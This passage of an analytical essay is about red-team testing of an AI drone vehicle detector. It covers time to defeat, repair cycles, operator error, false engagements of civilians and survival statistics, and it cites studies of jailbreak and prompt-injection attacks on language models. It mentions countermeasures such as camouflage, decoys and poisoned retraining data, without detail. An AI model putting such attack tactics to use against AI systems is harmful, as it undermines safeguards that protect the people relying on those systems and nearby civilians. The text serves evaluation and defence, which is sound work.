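The red team should also see roughly what a crew would see. If testers give the red team the confidence score for every pass, the test will be severe, but the time to defeat will be too short to predict how long a crew would take.

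SABER sets no advance limit on computing, but counts it when judging the red team. Tests should treat money, working days and vehicles the same way, because a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the effort behind it. *IH-Challenge* (2026) tested a language model before and after additional training, using 127 paid attackers who could refine their attempts. They succeeded in 36 percent of tasks against the original model, averaging 33 attempts per task, and in 12 percent against the hardened version, averaging 52. The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5 to 0.4 percent, a somewhat larger improvement than the task figures suggest.

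The attackers in that study could also earn bounties, usually $510 for each combination of model and task type. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest for human attackers that offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges. A red team on a fixed salary, working for the office that wants to field the drone, has much less reason to search hard for weaknesses.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen, 2025) recommends that AI red teams adopt the formal rules of engagement that cybersecurity teams already use. On the supply road, these rules would specify whether the red team may jam the drone's link, set out dummy trucks or intercept the scout drone. SABER counts only effects on a system's AI components, so ordinary jamming is outside its scope. A mission test should allow any safe action that could get trucks through. The results should list any action the rules exclude, because a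 good result doesn't show how the system would handle it.

### Attack, repair and a fresh red team

Testers should record why each attack worked or failed. *ACEA* (2026), a test arena for language models, records whether the defence blocked the attack at the input or altered the reply, the model refused unaided, or the attack succeeded. For the drone, testers would record whether the detector missed the truck, the operator rejected a correct prompt, the link failed or the drone lost its lock. Without this record, the owner might retrain a detector that was working properly. *ACEA* also lets testers set stopping conditions beforehand, such as a maximum number of rounds or a streak of wins.

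The owner then repairs the system while testers time the work. When the repair is ready, testers repeat every earlier attack as well as the latest one. *RvB* (2026), which tests language-model defences over several rounds, does the same to check whether a newer repair has undone an older one. Testers must also recheck civilian vehicles, since retraining can make a detector flag more of them.

After a few rounds, the owner has learned what the red team likes to do, and the team may have stopped looking for new ideas. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found a similar narrowing in automated attackers. In one experiment, the share of attacks that presented a harmful request as hypothetical rose from 16 to 56 percent between rounds 1 and 6. People may get bored with one approach, but they also tend to repeat what has worked.

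The fresh team should therefore see neither the first team's notes nor its trucks, and the owner shouldn't be able to repair anything until the fresh team has finished. A different attacker can change the result a lot. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) examined a benchmark in which software defends a simulated computer network and loses points for damage. One defender averaged −187 against the standard attacker, −1,116 against a second and −104 against a third. Since a fresh team isn't automatically a harder test, it is better to use several.

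*Gandalf the Red* (2025) analyses data from a game in which people try to trick a language model into revealing a password, and treats each player's session at a level as one random draw. By the same reasoning, testers would count a thousand truck passes by one red team as many observations of a single opponent. They can use those passes to estimate the hit rate against that team's tactics precisely, but can infer little about the hit rate against another team.

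### The operator and the update process

The test should include the operator because the detector's errors cause harm only through the operator's response to them. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) treats operators' reliance on a system as part of the system's performance. Suppose a detector produces 30 false prompts a day. If an operator with one drone rejects 95 percent of them and an operator with four drones rejects 80 percent, the detector leads to 1.5 false engagements a day in the first case and six in the second.

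A red team can exploit this by sending out dummies until the operator is tired or stops believing the prompts, and then sending the trucks. The Department of Defense manual requires operational tests to evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. To measure that, testers need ordinary operators who don't know when an army truck is coming. They also need a realistic amount of civilian traffic, because an operator who approves everything would get a perfect score if every vehicle were a target.

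The test should also include the update process. The people who will maintain the system should make the repairs, under the approval rules that will apply in service, because an overnight fix by a company's best engineers at the range doesn't show how long repairs will take in service. Testers should measure repair time from the first effective countermeasure, not from when the owner notices it. If noticing takes five days, collecting images two, training one, checking three and distribution one, the repair takes 12 days, and faster training would save less than a day.

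The red team should also be able to attack the updates, for example by putting misleading vehicles on the road in the hope that the owner will train on them. SABER plans to test such poisoned data, although DARPA doesn't guarantee that owners will use it for retraining. At least once, testers should declare an update faulty without warning and time how long the owner takes to return every drone to the previous version. The Pentagon's manual also allows a return to a safer mode, which for this drone could mean showing video without prompts.

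### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first defeat | Days from the red team's start to a confirmed win | Leaving out teams that never won |
| Cost to first defeat | Money, working days, vehicles and computing | Free help from the owner or testers |
| Success after each round | Hits per 100 army trucks, for old and new countermeasures | Reporting only the latest countermeasure |
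| Repair time | Days from the first effective countermeasure to a fix on every drone | Starting the clock when the owner notices |
| False engagements | Approved strikes per 10,000 civilian passes, before and after each repair | Counting prompts without the operator |
| Resources lost to decoys | Drones, operator time and missed trucks | Counting only the drones |

A developer might want to combine these into one score. SABER's score for red-team effectiveness is

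R = 1/(θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

where *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of creating the attack on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to one. If an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 8 km/h, *P* is 0.4. With *T* and *C* at 0.5 and equal weights, *R* is 2.1. A red team that slows the vehicle to 4 km/h but takes longer, so that *P* is 0.2 and *T* is 0.7, gets exactly the same score. These are quite different threats, so the parts should appear separately.

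The formula also needs care in the drone exercise, for which Bastian lists the mission failure rate as the measure under attack. If the formula is applied literally, *P* rises and *R* falls as the red team causes more failures. Using the mission success rate under attack avoids this problem.

Physical security has long used time to defeat as a measure. Burglary ratings for safes, for example, state how long a safe resists a break-in. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) describes a method modelled on these ratings that estimates the average time attackers at each of three skill levels would take to break into a computer system. Results for the drone should likewise state each red team's skill level and access.

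### No failures in 100 trials

Suppose the drone finds all of 100 army trucks. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. That chance is 5 percent when *p* is 2.95 percent, so testers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 percent. With no failures, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so testers would need about 300 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 percent.

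The limit of 3 percent applies only to the conditions of the test. If all 100 trucks were unpainted and drove by day, it doesn't cover painted trucks or trucks driving at dusk. The trials must also be independent. If testers make ten passes at each of ten parking places, and all ten passes at a place always give the same result, they have only ten independent trials, and the limit rises to about 26 percent.

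### Five red teams and 14 days

Suppose five red teams each have 14 days to defeat the system. Three succeed, on days 3, 5 and 9, and two have not succeeded by the end. The average for the three successful teams is 5.7 days, which understates how long the system resists attack because it leaves out the other two teams. One measure in *RvB*, the average number of attempts needed for a successful attack, has a similar weakness because it leaves out attacks that a repair has stopped altogether.

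Statisticians call the two unfinished results right-censored, because the time to defeat is known only to be more than 14 days. *Private and Collaborative Kaplan-Meier Estimators* (2023) gives medical examples, such as a patient who hasn't relapsed by the end of a study. The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share still undefeated. On each day with a defeat, the estimate is multiplied by 1 − *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of teams that succeed that day and *n* is the number still trying just before.

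| Day | Teams still trying | Teams that succeed | Estimated share undefeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 60% |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 40% |
| 14 | 2 | 0 | 40% |

The share first drops below half on day 9, so the median time to defeat is 9 days. The method also works when a team has to stop early. If one of the unsuccessful teams had left on day 4 because its vehicles broke down, only three teams would still have been trying on day 5 and two on day 9. The estimated shares for those days would be 53 and 27 percent, and the median would still be 9 days. *Too much information* (2022) uses the same method for computer programs that researchers had to stop before they finished.

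Another useful figure is the average number of days without a defeat up to the end of the test. Here it is (3 + 5 + 9 + 14 + 14)/5 = 9, which happens to equal the median. If the three defeats had come on days 8, 8 and 9, the median would be the same but the average would rise to 10.6. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses an equivalent measure for attacks on language models, because two models can end with the same share of successful attacks even though one took far more effort to break.

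Testing with five teams gives only a rough estimate of the median time needed to defeat the system. A 94 percent confidence interval runs from day 3 to some point after day 14. The test does show that some competent teams can defeat the system within days.

### An invented detector through three rounds

The numbers in this example are invented. The drone hits 80 of 100 army trucks that use no countermeasures. One red team attacks in rounds 1 and 2, and a new team attacks in round 3. After each confirmed defeat of the drone, testers send 100 trucks with the winning countermeasure past it. They also show each software version and its operators 10,000 recorded passes by civilian vehicles.

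| Invented results | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | Original | Original | Fresh |
| Software version under attack | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Countermeasure | Paint | Nets and dummy trucks | Branches, at dusk |
| Time to first defeat | 4 days | 9 days | 5 days |
| Red team's spending | $2,000 | $11,000 | $3,000 |
| Army trucks hit, of 100 | 36 | 44 | 41 |
| Drones lost to dummies | 0 | 31 | 0 |
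| Repair time | 12 days | 21 days | No repair allowed |
| Hits after repair, same countermeasure | 75 | 71 | – |
| Hits after repair, paint from round 1 | 75 | 57 | – |
| False engagements in 10,000 civilian passes, version under attack | 1 | 9 | 3 |

Most of the apparent progress after two rounds may have been specific to the original red team. That team needed more than twice as long and more than five times as much money to defeat version 2 as to defeat version 1, but the fresh team defeated version 3 in 5 days for $3,000. With only one fresh team, the difference could also be due to the people on it.

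The hit rates under attack were 36, 44 and 41, each with a margin of error of about 10 points, so the differences are too small to show that either repair helped against the next countermeasure. The repairs did work against the countermeasures they were made for, but the second partly undid the first. After the second repair, hits on painted trucks fell from 75 to 57, a drop that chance alone would rarely produce.

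The repairs were also slow. In the first cycle, the drone worked for 4 days and the repair took 12, so the drone was effective a quarter of the time. In the second, it was effective for 9 of 30 days. An enemy might need longer than the red team to find each countermeasure, which would raise both shares.

The 31 drones lost to dummies would cost $186,000 at $6,000 each, roughly the reported price of a Hornet. That is about 17 times what the red team spent in that round. These losses also explain part of the low hit rate, since the drones that dived on dummies could no longer hit trucks.

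The civilian results are the most worrying. The first repair restored the hit rate on painted trucks but raised false engagements from one to nine. Suppose the owner had agreed that the true false-engagement rate must be below 5 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence. Version 1 just meets that limit, with an upper confidence bound of 4.7 in 10,000. Version 2 fails, at 15.7. Version 3 made only three errors but also fails, at 7.8, and would need about 40,000 passes at the same error rate to meet the limit. Even that limit is loose, because it would allow a false engagement every two days on a road with 1,000 civilian vehicles a day.

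### Objections to adversarial testing

A red team may not act as the enemy would, and the Pentagon's guidebook for autonomous systems acknowledges that testers' assumptions about an opponent may be wrong. Red teams usually have less time than an enemy. Each SABER event will last at least seven days, while a Russian transport unit can experiment for months. A red team may also know more than an enemy does. DARPA writes that attacks on AI have mostly taken place in simulations or under unusually well-controlled physical conditions.

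As with a fixed test, a bad result is strong evidence against the system if the red team had only a crew's knowledge and budget. Testers can make a red team more like the enemy by recruiting people with different backgrounds, including soldiers who have driven supply trucks under threat from drones, and by updating its methods from recent combat.

Owners may also train their systems to beat the red team. A fresh red team protects against this only once, because the owner can train on its countermeasures as soon as it sees them. A force that tests many systems therefore needs a pool of red teams and must keep some of them away from each developer. This may be impossible in a small country whose few specialists all know one another, where a team from an allied country would be a reasonable substitute.

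Cost is a harder problem. The guidebook mentions staff, infrastructure and wear on the equipment. At $1,000 per person per day, five teams of ten working for 14 days would cost $700,000, the price of about 117 Hornets. That is reasonable for a force that plans to buy 10,000 drones but not for a workshop that builds 200, and no one could repeat the test for every update.

Most of the work can be made cheaper by using fixed tests for the first screening and software for some of the attacks. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends combining red teams with wider testing. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026) describes an automated attacker for simulated computer networks. A language model planned each campaign, and a second program, trained by trial and error, carried it out. Language models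 working alone couldn't sustain attacks that took several stages. Nasr and colleagues report that people still outperform automated methods, particularly against complicated systems. An owner could therefore run automated attacks on every update and reserve human teams for major versions.

The last objection is that publishing the findings will help attackers, while withholding them will help only the owner. SABER's events require security clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication. Secrecy matters more for AI than for ordinary software because, according to Sinha and colleagues, AI's flaws often have no complete fix. But secrecy also lets an owner hide a bad result. An independent body can see everything and publish the false engagement rates while the countermeasures stay secret. Those rates would be of little use to a truck crew. Time to defeat is more sensitive, because an enemy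 who learns that it is short will know that a countermeasure is worth looking for.

### Acting on the result

The Pentagon's guidebook recommends documenting the tolerated risk and the acceptable range of behaviour before deployment. The limits suggested here are stricter for false engagements than for missed trucks.

An owner should delay fielding the drones if their false engagement rate isn't reliably below its limit, even if their hit rate is excellent. The owner should also delay if it can't return all the drones to an earlier version, because a faulty update would then stay in use until somebody fixed it. Finally, the owner should delay if a red team finds a cheap way to make a drone strike vehicles the team chooses, since an enemy could use it to direct strikes at civilians.

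If paint or nets defeat a drone quickly, that is a weaker reason for delay. A drone that works for four days and then needs a 12-day repair can still be worth having if it is cheap and commanders have other ways to stop trucks. Commanders would need to know its time to defeat and repair time so that they don't plan an operation around a hit rate of 80 percent.

Limited use makes sense when a system fails only in conditions that its owner can recognise and avoid. Version 3 of the invented detector fails on false engagements, so it shouldn't patrol a road with civilian traffic. It could operate on a road that only the army uses, provided observers regularly confirm this. Requiring an operator's approval doesn't solve the problem, because operators approved all three of its false engagements. Limiting each operator to one drone might solve it, but the owner would have to test that first.

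Once the drones are in the field, one confirmed false engagement should be enough to switch them to their safer mode until investigators know the cause. If the cause is the detector or how operators use it, the owner should withdraw the version and return it to service only after a repair has passed the civilian checks. For missed trucks, the owner can wait for a statistical signal, such as a hit rate that stays below an agreed minimum for several weeks. Withdrawal then depends on whether the remaining hits justify the cost of the drones.

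DoD also recommends that red teams keep attacking autonomous systems after fielding. They should do so at least after every major update and whenever units report a new countermeasure.
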